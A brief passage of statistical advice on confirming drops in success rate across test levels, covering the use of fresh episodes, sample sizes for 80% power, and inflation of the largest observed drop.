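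Results can still suggest new levels to test, provided the final test uses new episodes. Reusing the episodes that first showed a drop would count any chance effect in them twice. About 200 new episodes at each of levels 4 and 5 would give an 80% chance of confirming a drop from 90% to 80%. But the largest drop in a sweep is often partly due to chance, so the true drop may be smaller. If the true success rate falls only to 85%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop requires about 680 episodes per level.
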